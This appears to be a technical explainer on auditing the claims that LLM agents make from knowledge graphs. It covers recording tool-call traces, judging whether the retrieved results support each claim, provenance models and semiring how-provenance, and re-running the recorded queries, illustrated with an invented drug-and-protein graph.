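# Auditing what LLM agents claim from a knowledge graph by recording and re-running their retrievals

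## Knowledge graphs, agents and the record of a retrieval

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links between entities. People used to write the queries themselves, but now a large language model (LLM) often does. The model looks up a few facts, reads them, looks up some more and then writes an answer in prose. If the software around the model records those lookups, a second person can later compare each statement in the answer with what the graph returned. Auditing an agent's answer means making that comparison and knowing how much it proves.

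### Graphs and triples

Researchers still disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines one broadly as a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes representing entities and edges representing relations between them. The current use of the phrase dates from 2012, when Google announced its own graph. Wikidata and DBpedia are open to everyone, while banks, retailers and search companies keep private graphs.

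A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Santiago, capital of, Chile". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defines a format for these graphs, RDF, and a language for querying it, SPARQL. Some graph databases, including Neo4j, use Cypher instead.

A knowledge graph may not show why a fact is missing. Hogan and colleagues describe a graph of Chilean tourism that has no start date for a food truck festival. The graph simply lacks that edge, so someone who queries it cannot tell whether the organisers have yet to pick a date or nobody has entered it. Graphs also change as people add and correct triples, so a statement about what a graph contains needs to specify the version. A snapshot is a fixed, identified version.

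### Agents and tool calls

An LLM by itself only produces text. An LLM agent runs the model in a loop with software that can act on that text. The model generates a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The software, which alone has access to the database, executes the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) built a simple version of this for graphs. Their agent has four tools. One finds a node by a property such as its name, another returns every node directly linked to a given node, and a third lists the distinct values of a property. A deterministic program runs each of these as a Cypher query. The fourth tool, "think", returns the text the model passes to it, so the model's stated plan appears in the record next to its queries. The loop continues until the model gives an answer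 or reaches 30 rounds. An auditor has to separate the "think" entries from the rest of the record, because they don't come from the database.

An agent can also answer without consulting the graph. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a commercial registry held in Neo4j. The agent may make no tool call if the conversation already contains the information or the question is unrelated to the database, but the user still gets a fluent paragraph.

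### Graph or memory

Fluency is a poor guide to whether a claim came from the graph, because the model's weights also hold a good deal of factual knowledge from its training text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, and a sentence based on it looks just like one based on the graph.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, measured how much models' own knowledge can contribute to their answers. Six models, including GPT-5, answered 125 questions about Wikidata under a prompt that let them combine the supplied triples with what they already knew. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer it includes. The models averaged 0.627 with the right triples, 0.231 with triples from an unrelated part of the graph, and 0.299, close to half the score with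 the right triples, with none. The models had almost certainly trained on Wikidata, which is public, so they would be able to answer much less from memory about a company's private graph.

A model with access to the graph can still make mistakes by answering partly from memory. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, consider the question of which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. An agent may retrieve the directors from the graph but decide from memory which of them are American. It could then wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British, even though nearly everything else behind the answer came from the graph.

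Liu and colleagues also scored two earlier graph-exploring agents, ToG and PoG, on how far their answers rested on the graph. An answer earned full marks if it came entirely from queries, half if the model completed it from memory, and none if it came entirely from memory. On a benchmark of complex questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the model, the two agents averaged 30.3 and 37.1 out of 100. The researchers devised this scale themselves and use it to compare their method with the older ones, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the mechanism. On an easier benchmark, the same model reached an F1 of 47.7 out of 100 with no graph access, so correct answers alone are weak evidence that an agent consulted the graph.

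Ghandi and colleagues removed the ambiguity by testing on synthetic graphs with random, meaningless labels that no model can have read about. Nobody can do that with a graph of real drugs, so an auditor needs a record of the retrieval.

### Five triples, three calls, five claims

A small invented graph shows what such a record looks like. Snapshot 12 of the graph holds five triples.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
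|---|---|---|
| Drug A | inhibits | Protein P |
| Drug B | inhibits | Protein P |
| Protein P | is associated with | Disease D |
| Drug A | was tested in | Trial T1 |
| Drug B | was tested in | Trial T2 |

A user asks an agent what is known about Drug A. The agent makes three calls, and the software that executes them writes down each one:

| Step | Operation | Arguments | Result | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
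| 1 | Look up an entity | Drug A | Drug A (entry found) | 12 |
| 2 | List what a drug inhibits | Drug A | Protein P | 12 |
| 3 | List the diseases associated with a protein | Protein P | Disease D | 12 |

The lookup in step 1 returns the drug's entry, which contains its name and identifier but not its links. The table is a trace, an ordered record of the retrieval operations behind an answer, with their inputs and results. It is a runtime trace because the software that ran the retrievals wrote it. A model's own account of what it looked up, or a citation it attaches to a sentence, is a declared trace and deserves less trust.

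The agent then replies: "Drug A inhibits Protein P, which is associated with Disease D, and it treats that disease. It was tested in Trial T1. No other drug in the graph inhibits Protein P." To check this, an auditor first splits it into claims, each a single statement that someone can check separately:

1. Drug A inhibits Protein P.
2. Protein P is associated with Disease D.
3. Drug A treats Disease D.
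4. Drug A was tested in Trial T1.
5. No other drug in the graph inhibits Protein P.

The last of these is an absence claim, a claim that the graph holds no entity or link of some kind. The wording of the reply doesn't set any of the five claims apart, and judging each one first requires a rule about what a recorded result can support.

### Provenance, from PROV to PROV-AGENT

Records of where data came from are called provenance, and they are much older than LLM agents. The standard vocabulary is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model with three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a table. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities; one of the standard's examples is running a SPARQL query over a triple store. An agent is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the term covers people and organisations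 as well as software.

Step 2 of the Drug A trace fits this vocabulary easily. The call is an activity that used two entities, the argument "Drug A" and snapshot 12, and generated a third, the result "Protein P". The LLM agent is a PROV agent with a role in the call. The requirement that entities have fixed aspects is also a good reason to include the snapshot column. W3C warns that provenance is hard to state precisely when the thing described keeps changing, and cites the data behind a daily weather report. A live graph has the same problem, which a numbered snapshot avoids because it doesn't change.

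PROV also has a derivation relation, which holds when one entity is a transformation of another or was constructed from it. Derivation requires that an activity use the first entity and then generate the second, but it also requires that the first influence the second. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but people would not normally say that the painting derives from it. Similarly, when an agent retrieves a fact and then writes a sentence, the trace shows that the retrieval came first, but not whether the fact influenced the sentence.

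*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to agent runs. It adds types for the AI agent, each tool execution and each model invocation, and it records each invocation's prompt, response and model details, such as provider and temperature. The programmer only has to add a one-line marker to a tool's code, which makes the system store the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs, and a wrapper around the model, which stores the prompts and responses. For the Drug A run, the most useful thing missing from the table is the full prompt from which the model wrote its reply, including the three results, and PROV-AGENT would record it.

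Souza and colleagues' use case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in a workflow still under development. After each layer, a physics model scores the possible next settings, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can spoil everything printed afterwards, and engineers want to trace the damage back to its source. Souza and colleagues want the record to show, among other things, which input data led an agent to a particular decision. The record lists the data the agent had when it decided, but that doesn't establish which of the data influenced the decision.

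### What the run did and what supports what

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, centres on this gap. It separates execution provenance from evidence tracing. Execution provenance is a graph of the whole run, showing which steps took place, what each one consumed and produced, and what triggered it. Evidence tracing is a view of that graph that omits the procedural links and keeps those about content, chiefly which evidence supports or contradicts which claim. PROV covers most of execution provenance, but it has no relation for support, because its relations describe how things came about and don't compare their content.

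Neither view can replace the other. Suppose a second agent had asked about Protein P's diseases before asking what Drug A inhibits, and then written the same reply. Its execution provenance would differ from the first agent's, but the links between evidence and claims would be identical. A tool's output can also change an agent's decision without justifying it. When a model produces a claim from parametric knowledge while a document is in its context, Wang and colleagues record no derivation from the document.

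Software can log links that show which step used what, but links of support require judgement. In the survey's definition, evidence supports a claim if taking the evidence as given raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold that the auditors fixed in advance. A reader can judge this from the evidence and the claim alone, whether or not the agent ever read the evidence, so more detailed logging does not help. Results from a knowledge graph are exact enough to allow a stricter test, in which the trace supports a claim if the claim follows from results recorded in the trace, whether or not it is true.

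Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, encountered the same division when they built a tool for reviewing agent sessions. A log can contain everything that happened, but the reviewer still has to work out which events matter for a particular conclusion. Their tool extracts the basic records with a fixed procedure, then a second model groups them and links evidence to claims. They tell reviewers to treat the records as evidence and the links as an interpretation.

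### Four questions

An auditor with a trace and a claim can ask four things:

1. Is the trace genuine? Did these calls take place, with these arguments and these results?
2. Does the trace support the claim?
3. Does the trace explain the answer? Did the recorded results have any effect on what the model wrote?
4. Is the claim true?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) show this for the last three questions in *Context or Knowledge*, using one-sentence documents instead of triples. They gave models a document, asked for the capital of France, and instructed them to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their own knowledge. When the document said "The capital of France is Tokyo", the models answered Tokyo. The document supports and explains that answer, but the answer is false. When the document said "Snow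 melted slowly on the hills", they answered Paris, which is true but has no support in the document. They also answered Paris when the document said "The capital of France is Paris". That answer is both supported and true, but the models gave the same answer with the snow document, so the support does not establish where the answer came from.

A claim can still be false when its source is known. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small classifiers that use a model's internal states to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights. Models made significantly more errors when they drew on the wrong source, but drawing on the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

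Whether a trace is genuine is a separate question from how it bears on a claim. Suppose the second call in the Drug A run never took place and somebody typed the row in afterwards. The row would still read "Protein P", and it would bear on the claim that Drug A inhibits Protein P just as it did before. An auditor cannot detect this from the trace alone and needs something from outside it, such as the graph itself or a record that the agent's operator could not have edited.

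The other questions also require different evidence. An auditor can judge support from the trace and the claim alone, but has to run the model again without a result to find out whether it affected the answer. Whether Drug A really inhibits Protein P has to be tested in a laboratory, because snapshot 12 shows only that the triple was in the graph when the agent queried it.

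## When a recorded retrieval supports a claim

To decide whether a trace supports an answer, an auditor splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim as a triple or a query, matches the names in it to identifiers in the graph, and looks for the result among the recorded calls. Software can do the lookup exactly, but the first three steps involve interpreting English, and a mistake in any of them carries through to the verdict.

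### From a sentence to a lookup

The first sentence of the reply about Drug A contains three of the five claims, so an auditor judging the sentence as a whole would have to pass or fail all three together. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for checking model-written text against its sources, uses a language model to split a claim repeatedly until no part can be split further. In one example, a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of a move into healthcare. The sources might confirm the purchases but contain nothing about the reason for them, so *VeriTrail* counts a claim as fully supported only if the sources strongly imply every part of it.

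Each positive claim then becomes a triple, such as "Drug A, treats, Disease D". An absence claim becomes a query and its expected result. For "no other drug in the graph inhibits Protein P", the query lists the drugs that inhibit Protein P, and the result should be Drug A alone. The relation has to be one that the graph uses, so the auditor may have to interpret the reply's wording. If the reply had read "Drug A acts on Protein P", the auditor would have to decide whether "acts on" means "inhibits". The example graph has only three relations, and "treats" isn't one of them, so no lookup on snapshot 12 could return a "treats" link between Drug A and Disease D.

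A graph gives each entity an identifier, which in RDF is a string called an IRI that often looks like a web address. One drug may have a generic name and several brand names, and two people may share a name, so the auditor has to settle which identifier the reply's words refer to before comparing anything with the trace.

The lookup uses the whole trace entry. In step 2 of the Drug A run, the recorded result is just "Protein P". The triple "Drug A inhibits Protein P" comes from combining that result with the argument (Drug A) and the operation (listing what a drug inhibits). An auditor therefore needs each tool's definition as well as the trace. If the tool had listed every protein linked in any way to the drug, the same result would have supported a much weaker claim.

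### Entities and relations

A trace gives entity support to an entity if a call made before the agent's statement returned the entity's identifier. It gives relation support to a triple if such a call returned that typed link in that direction. An identifier that appears only as an argument doesn't count, because the model wrote the argument and could have invented it. For example, Drug A has entity support because the lookup in step 1 found its entry, not because the model typed "Drug A" into step 2.

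Relation support is much harder to get than entity support. The trace returned the entities Drug A, Protein P and Disease D. They form six ordered pairs, so the graph's three relations allow eighteen possible triples between different entities, and the trace returned two of them. An agent could claim any of the other sixteen, including "Protein P inhibits Drug A", and every name in its answer would still have entity support.

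Entity support is still worth checking, because software can check it without any judgement if the agent has only one way to get data. Tacheny (2026), in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence*, built such an agent to diagnose faults in telecom and datacentre equipment. Its graph is a digital twin, a model of the equipment and the services that depend on it, with technicians' notes attached. The agent has five typed tools, which find a service, return the resources behind it, return a resource's notes, return its events, and publish the diagnosis. The agent can get graph data only through these tools, so any identifier it mentions that no earlier call returned is made up. The publishing tool also takes identifiers for the faulty resources and the supporting notes, so that part of the answer needs no name matching. Each tool covers one relation, so an auditor can check calls one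 at a time, whereas a single SPARQL query can combine several relations.

Tacheny ran four models ten times on each of nine invented incidents, for a total of 360 runs. Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, never mentioned an identifier that the tools had not returned. Of the identifiers that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned, 2.11% had not been returned by the tools. The graph had only six resources, and the prompt told the agent to read the notes and events of every resource behind the affected service. These low rates may therefore not carry over to a graph with millions of entities.

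A diagnosis can have entity support and still be wrong. In the same runs, Llama 3.3 70B invented no identifiers, but on the three incidents where the evidence was spread over several resources, it got the whole diagnosis right (the cause, its type and the exact supporting notes) in only 10% of completed runs. It retrieved real entities but drew the wrong connections between them.

### Verdicts on the Drug A reply

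The definitions settle all five claims from the example.

| Claim | Entities | Relation | Verdict from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A inhibits Protein P | Both returned | Returned in step 2 | Supported |
| Protein P is associated with Disease D | Both returned | Returned in step 3 | Supported |
| Drug A treats Disease D | Both returned | Never returned, and not in snapshot 12 | Unsupported |
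| Drug A was tested in Trial T1 | Trial T1 never returned | Never returned, though it is in snapshot 12 | Unsupported |
| No other drug in the graph inhibits Protein P | Does not apply | No call listed the inhibitors of Protein P | Unsupported, and the missing query would refute it |

The three failures need different repairs. The agent should drop the claim about treatment or present it as a guess. It could keep the claim about Trial T1 if it made one more call, which would return the link. It must drop the fifth claim, because a query for the drugs that inhibit Protein P returns Drug B as well as Drug A.

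The claim about Trial T1 also shows why an auditor should check the trace before the graph. Someone who checked the reply directly against snapshot 12 would find the triple and pass the claim. That check would confirm that the graph contains the fact, but it would miss that the agent had not looked it up. The claim may have come from the model's training text or been a guess.

The four positive claims name four entities, Drug A, Protein P, Disease D and Trial T1. The trace returned three of them, so entity support is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Relation support is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Both scores exclude the absence claim because there is no link to find. An auditor should report the two scores separately, since a reader couldn't tell from their average, 0.625, that half of the stated links are unsupported.

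Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a single score, provenance coverage, for agents that search the literature and write research reports:

PCov = (number of claims with a complete provenance path) ÷ (total number of claims)

A provenance path runs from the sources through any reasoning steps to the claim. If only the links that the trace returned count as paths, the reply's coverage is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. But the agent could present a path for the treatment claim, from the results of steps 2 and 3 through a reasoning step to "Drug A treats Disease D". This path is complete, so it would raise coverage to 0.6, even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

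Rasheed and colleagues therefore add a second score, provenance soundness. It is the share of claim-citation pairs in which the cited source entails the claim strongly enough to pass a threshold. Suppose the reply cited step 2 for the first claim, step 3 for the second, and both steps for the third. Two of these four pairs pass, so soundness is 0.5.

### Conclusions from several links

"Drug A inhibits a protein that is associated with Disease D" follows from the results of steps 2 and 3 together, but from neither alone, so a strict pairwise score would give this claim zero out of two. Metropolitansky and Larson make the same point with their startups example, where one text may mention one purchase, a second text another, and a third the healthcare strategy, and only the three together support the sentence. An auditor should therefore test a multi-hop claim, one that combines several links,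 against all of its evidence at once. The links have to meet at the same identifier. Here Protein P is the object of the first link and the subject of the second, so the claim has support even though no single call returned all of it.

"Drug A treats Disease D" goes further, because it replaces two links with a new one, and that step needs a rule. Wang and Wu (2026) write such rules as R1 ; R2 ⊆ R3 in *PAGR*, a mathematical framework for retrieval from graphs. If R1 links a first entity to a second and R2 links the second to a third, then R3 links the first to the third. For example, if all three relations are "is located in", a laboratory located in a city is also located in the country where the city is located. A program starts from the stored triples and applies every declared rule repeatedly until no new triples appear, which must happen eventually in a finite graph.

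Wang and Wu prove that every conclusion reached this way is true if the stored triples are true and the rules are valid. The claim about treatment fails the second condition. It would need the rule "inhibits ; is associated with ⊆ treats", which is false in general. A protein can be associated with a disease because it protects patients against the disease, and then a drug that inhibits the protein might make them worse.

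In this framework, every statement has one of three statuses. A base fact is supported by admitted source evidence. A derived fact has a derivation, which is a tree with base facts at its leaves and a declared rule at each step. Everything else is a hypothesis, and neither a high similarity score nor a model's assertion can make it a fact. Finding a derivation may take a lot of computing, but the time to check one grows only in proportion to its size. An agent that claims a derived fact could therefore attach the derivation to its answer, so that an auditor could check it without having to search for it.

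Under this scheme, the claim about treatment is a hypothesis presented as a fact. The agent stated it in the same sentence and tone as two retrieved links. "Drug A may be worth testing against Disease D" would have described the evidence better. Many useful answers are inferences, such as Tacheny's diagnoses. No link in the digital twin records that a database caused a slowdown; the agent infers it from notes about a software upgrade or a faulty power unit. An auditor can confirm that the notes exist and that the agent read them, but must also read them to judge the inference.

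### How-provenance

A claim can also follow from the graph in more than one way, which matters when someone later removes or doubts a triple. Give three of the triples in snapshot 12 a letter each:

- x: Drug A inhibits Protein P
- y: Protein P is associated with Disease D
- z: Drug B inhibits Protein P

Now take the claim that Disease D is linked to some inhibitor, in the sense that some drug inhibits a protein associated with it. Either x and y together or z and y together are enough, which gives the expression

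x·y + z·y

Multiplication joins triples that are used together, and addition separates alternatives. Replacing a triple's letter with 0 shows what happens if that triple is removed. Without x, the expression becomes z·y, so the claim is still supported through Drug B. Without y, both terms become 0 and the claim has no support.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced these expressions for database queries in *Provenance Semirings* (2007) and called them how-provenance. Earlier methods listed the set of rows that contributed to a result. For the claim about Disease D, that set is {x, y, z}, which doesn't show that the claim needs y but not x. In the paper's example, two results of one query both have the set {r, s}, but their expressions are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If row r is unreliable, every term of the first expression is in doubt, but the second still has the term 2s², which uses only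 s.

A database can compute the expression while it runs the query. Each stored row starts with its own letter. When the query joins two rows, the database multiplies their expressions, and when several rows produce the same result, it adds them. This arithmetic has no subtraction and follows the rules of a commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication. Order doesn't matter in either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0.

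Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the finished expression gives the same result as carrying those values through the query from the start. An auditor can therefore compute x·y + z·y once and use it for several purposes. Setting each letter to 1 and using ordinary arithmetic gives 2, the number of ways to derive the claim. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) describes a version for security levels, in which multiplication takes the stricter level and addition takes the more lenient one. If x is secret, z is confidential and y is public, the result is confidential, so a reader with that clearance can see a full derivation through Drug B.

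Derivations often share triples, so combining their probabilities takes more care. In *SPARQLcirc*, Wu, Hernández and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drug-interaction graph in which each link has a probability. Two routes of three links lead from aspirin to omeprazole, with probabilities of 0.680 and 0.471, and both end with the same link. Treating the routes as independent gives a probability of 0.831 that at least one holds. The correct figure is 0.774, because both routes fail if the shared link is false. The two derivations of the claim about Disease D also share a link, y, so they give less extra assurance than two independent derivations would.

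The Drug A trace returned x and y but not z. An auditor who used only the trace would write x·y and conclude that the claim depends on Drug A. One complete derivation is enough to support the claim, but the auditor must query the snapshot to find the second one.

### Provenance for SPARQL queries

When each call covers one relation, the trace shows nearly the whole derivation. But a SPARQL query can join many triples in a single call and return only the final value, so the record of that call doesn't identify the triples behind it. In an extreme case, a path query for drugs connected to aspirin by any number of interactions returns pairs of drugs without the links between them. The result supports the claim that the drugs in each pair are connected, but not a claim about any particular link between them.

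*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) fills this gap for queries without such open-ended paths. An LLM first extracts triples from text passages, and the system stores each triple with an identifier and the exact position of the words it came from. The LLM then translates a question into SPARQL, and an existing tool, NPCS, rewrites that query so that the database returns each answer with its how-provenance. For a question about the film *Kafr Kasem*, the database returned "Lebanese" with a product of two identifiers, which means that the answer used two triples jointly. A reader can follow each identifier to its triple and from there to the passage. The system returns the query result as the answer, without a model rewriting it.

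El Amrani and Galárraga tried this on 400 questions that each require several facts, 200 from the benchmark 2WikiMultiHopQA and 200 from MuSiQue. They obtained a complete trail from answer to text for 193 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 118 of the MuSiQue questions. Another 16 MuSiQue questions got an answer but no readable provenance. The LLM saw the expected answers and the relevant evidence while it built the graphs and wrote the queries, so the results show how often the method can produce a trail under favourable conditions and do not measure its accuracy on new questions.

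In one case that El Amrani and Galárraga inspected by hand, the question asks when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The query returned 1986, which is correct, and the passages supported both triples behind it. But neither triple established that Acornsoft published the game, because the LLM had left that relation out of the query. The provenance accurately recorded a query that didn't match the question. An auditor who only followed the identifiers back to their sources would have accepted the answer, so the check also has to compare the query with the claim.

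### Counts, absence, "all" and "only"

Retrieved links can support "Drug A inhibits Protein P", but some claims also depend on what a query did not return. "At least two drugs inhibit Protein P" needs two links, while "exactly two" needs a call that lists all the inhibitors and returns only two. If the tool stops after a fixed number of rows, the trace has to include that limit, or an auditor can't tell whether the list is complete. The rows must also stand for different drugs, because a drug with two identifiers would be counted twice.

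A recorded retrieval supports an absence claim only if the query was broad enough to find a counterexample and the recorded result contains none. It is not enough that a link is missing from the trace. Step 2 of the Drug A run listed what Drug A inhibits, which doesn't show whether other drugs inhibit Protein P. To check that, the agent would have had to query Protein P for its inhibitors.

How-provenance in its original form doesn't cover these claims, because Green and colleagues limited it to positive queries, which have no way of requiring that something be missing. *Provenance for SPARQL queries* (2012) extended the approach to SPARQL's MINUS and NOT EXISTS, the constructs that express such a requirement. Wu and colleagues use a version with the logical operators "and", "or" and "not". In that notation, "Drug A inhibits Protein P and no other drug does" becomes

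x ∧ ¬z

which means "x and not z". Snapshot 12 contains both triples, so the expression is false. Removing z would make it true, whereas removing a triple can never create support for a purely positive claim. The expression has letters only for triples that are in the graph. If snapshot 12 had lacked z, the expression would have been plain x, with no warning that somebody might add Drug B the next day, so an absence claim in particular has to name its snapshot.

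An empty result can also mislead. El Amrani and Galárraga describe a question about when the father of a man named Aldobrandino was born. The graph contained both the link to the father and his date of birth, but under two different identifiers, so the query could not connect them and returned nothing. An agent that then reported "the graph has no date of birth for Aldobrandino's father" would have been making a false statement about the graph, even though it was based on a genuine recorded result. Provenance could not reveal the fault, because an empty result has no derivation to inspect. El Amrani and Galárraga found it by examining the graph and the query directly. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes why-not provenance, a kind of provenance for missing results, as an explanation of why a row is not in a query's result.

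Claims that use "all" or "only" combine the two kinds of evidence. For example, an agent might claim that every drug in the graph that inhibits Protein P was tested in a trial. To support this, it could list the inhibitors, which returns Drug A and Drug B, and then look up each drug's trials, which returns T1 and T2. On snapshot 12, these three calls are enough, and the claim holds. A single query for inhibitors without a trial would also support the claim if it returned nothing. If the agent had looked up Drug A's trial but not Drug B's, the trace would support the claim for Drug A but not for every inhibitor. The claim "Only Drug A inhibits Protein P" has two parts. The trace supports the positive claim that Drug A inhibits Protein P, but the graph refutes the absence claim that no other drug does, because Drug B is also an inhibitor.

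### The right source at the right time

Agents often draw on several tools in one run, and may credit the wrong one in their answer. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that writes "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." The finding is not in the chart but in the abstract of a clinical trial, which the agent had also retrieved. A checker that pools all the retrieved text will find support for the claim and pass it, although a doctor would read the sentence as a fact about this patient.

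ProvenanceGuard keeps the sources separate. It splits the answer into claims and matches each claim to the source whose text is closest in meaning. A language-inference model then estimates whether that source entails the claim, and a classifier combines this estimate with other signals, such as whether the numbers in the claim also appear in the source. Separately, ProvenanceGuard compares the source it matched with the one the answer names. It blocks the whole answer if any claim is unsupported or attributed to the wrong source.

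Alvarez and colleagues collected 281 traces from a medical agent and labelled 2,325 claims from 266 of them. They held out 361 of the claims for the final test. Language models proposed the labels, and human experts reviewed the ones in the held-out set. On that set, ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but also 67 that had support. It chose the right source for 85.8% of the claims that had one. MiniCheck, an existing checker that ignores sources, detected unsupported claims about as well, so ProvenanceGuard's main gain is in matching claims to their sources.

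That gain shrinks when the sources resemble each other. On a harder set with many near-duplicates, such as charts of different patients with similar problems, ProvenanceGuard chose the right source for about half of the claims. It identified both the source and how that source bore on the claim in only 22.9% of cases, and in 17.9% for claims about counts and summaries. In another test, the system caught all 50 attribution errors that the researchers planted, but each was a simple swap between chart and literature. A knowledge-graph trace makes this task easier if every entry records which graph and snapshot it came from, because the auditor can look up the source instead of inferring it from wording.

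A retrieval must also come before the claim it supports. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) presents GraphRail, a system for auditing agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. GraphRail turns each reasoning step into triples and compares them only with evidence that the agent retrieved before that step. In the Drug A run, suppose the model had written "Protein P is associated with Disease D" in its notes right after step 2, and step 3 had then returned that link. The result would support the same claim in the final reply but not in the notes, because the model was guessing when it wrote them.

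The rule matters because early guesses influence later searches. An agent that assumes the wrong disease will look up facts about that disease, and a proper retrieval will support each of those facts. Jeon and colleagues had annotators review the runs of the search agent Search-R1 step by step. Of the 2WikiMultiHopQA runs that ended in the right answer, only 44.9% had no errors in their steps.

GraphRail also turns the question into the triples that an answer would need, and labels a triple "missing" if the agent never retrieved evidence for it. El Amrani and Galárraga found this kind of gap in the *Labyrinth* query, and an audit that starts from the agent's claims can overlook it.

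GraphRail raises many false alarms. On another benchmark, HotpotQA, the version with a 4-billion-parameter model caught 96.0% of Search-R1's faulty runs, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. But only 58.1% of the runs it flagged were faulty, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. About 55% of all the runs contained an error, so a checker that flagged every run would have had about 55% precision and 100% recall. GraphRail has to extract triples from both the retrieved text and the model's reasoning, then match them approximately. With a knowledge graph, the evidence already consists of triples, so only the agent's words need converting.

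### When splitting or matching goes wrong

The same reply can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims. If the auditor's software misses the claim that Drug A treats Disease D, relation support for the reply rises from 2 out of 4 to 2 out of 3. If it keeps that claim but lists "Drug A inhibits Protein P" twice in different words, the score becomes 3 out of 5. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if the same method split both answers, and even then the method may work better on one agent's writing style.

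Alvarez and colleagues compared the output of ProvenanceGuard's rule-based splitter with a reference list of 263 claims from 59 answers. The splitter produced 382 claims and recovered 93.5% of those on the list, but more than a third of its claims matched nothing there. Because ProvenanceGuard blocks an answer if any claim fails, each extra claim could cause it to block a good answer. Among the matched claims that contained a number, date or similar value, the splitter preserved the value exactly in only 56.3%. This error can instead let an unchecked claim through. If a reply states that Drug A inhibits Protein P "at doses above 50 mg" and the splitter drops the dose, the trace supports the remaining claim, and the auditor passes the statement without checking the dose.

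Name matching can also make a supported claim look unsupported, or a false claim look supported. The first error happens if the auditor doesn't recognise a brand name as Drug A. The second can happen if the auditor matches the name to a different drug that the agent also looked up, and approximate matching makes this more likely. GraphRail compares texts by similarity of meaning and accepts a triple if its weakest field scores at least 0.60. This is sensible, since a close match on the drug can't make up for a poor match on the relation. But GraphRail also compares each entity with both ends of the candidate triple, because extraction from text sometimes reverses them. "Protein P inhibits Drug A" would therefore match the link that step 2 returned. Exact identifiers and a fixed direction avoid this problem, so an auditor with a knowledge-graph trace should use approximate matching only to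 suggest which identifier a name refers to, and then compare the triples exactly.

A reply's claims can also match the trace perfectly when the agent has looked up the wrong entity. If two drugs share a name and the lookup in step 1 returns the wrong one, every later call will use the wrong identifier. To notice the error, the auditor has to compare the entry found in step 1 with what the user asked about. The trace must therefore store enough of the entry, such as a description or a registry number, to tell the two drugs apart.

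## Re-running the recorded retrievals

The verdicts on the Drug A reply relied on the recorded results being accurate. Step 3 of the trace reads "Disease D", so the trace supports the claim that Protein P is associated with Disease D. It would still support that claim if the graph had returned "Disease E" and a bug had recorded "Disease D" instead. An auditor with a copy of the graph can catch such an error by re-running the calls.

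### The procedure

To replay a trace is to execute each recorded operation again, with its recorded arguments, on the recorded snapshot, and to compare the new result with the recorded one. No language model takes part. In pseudocode:

```
for each entry in the trace:
    graph = load(entry.snapshot)
    if graph is missing or hash(graph) differs from the published hash:
        report "not checked"
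    else:
        new = run(entry.operation, entry.arguments, graph)
        if the call could not run:
            report "not checked"
        else if normalise(new) equals normalise(entry.result):
            report "match"
        else:
            report "mismatch"
```

The hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the snapshot file, and `normalise` removes differences that don't matter, such as spacing.

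Re-running the Drug A trace makes three calls to snapshot 12. Looking up Drug A returns its entry, listing what it inhibits returns Protein P, and listing that protein's diseases returns Disease D, so all three results match the trace. If step 2 had recorded "Protein Q", the procedure would report a mismatch there but still report a match at step 3, because step 3 uses its own recorded argument rather than the output of step 2.

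The matches strengthen the two claims that the trace supports, because they confirm that snapshot 12 returns the results behind those claims. They add no support for the other three, because replay repeats only the calls in the trace. It doesn't retrieve Drug A's trials or any other drugs that inhibit Protein P.

A call that fails to run needs its own label, "not checked", because the failure is not evidence that the record is false. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, made this distinction when they re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In one test, a run exhausted its computing resources before it finished, and they counted it as unknown because they had not observed a different result.

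### Three operations called replay

Researchers also use "replay" for two other operations, which test different things.

| Operation | Does the model run? | Does anything query the graph? | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing the retrievals again | No | Yes | The graph returns the recorded results |
| Running the whole agent again | Yes | Usually | The agent behaved the same way twice |
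| Serving recorded responses from a cache | No | No | The program around the model is reproducible from its log |

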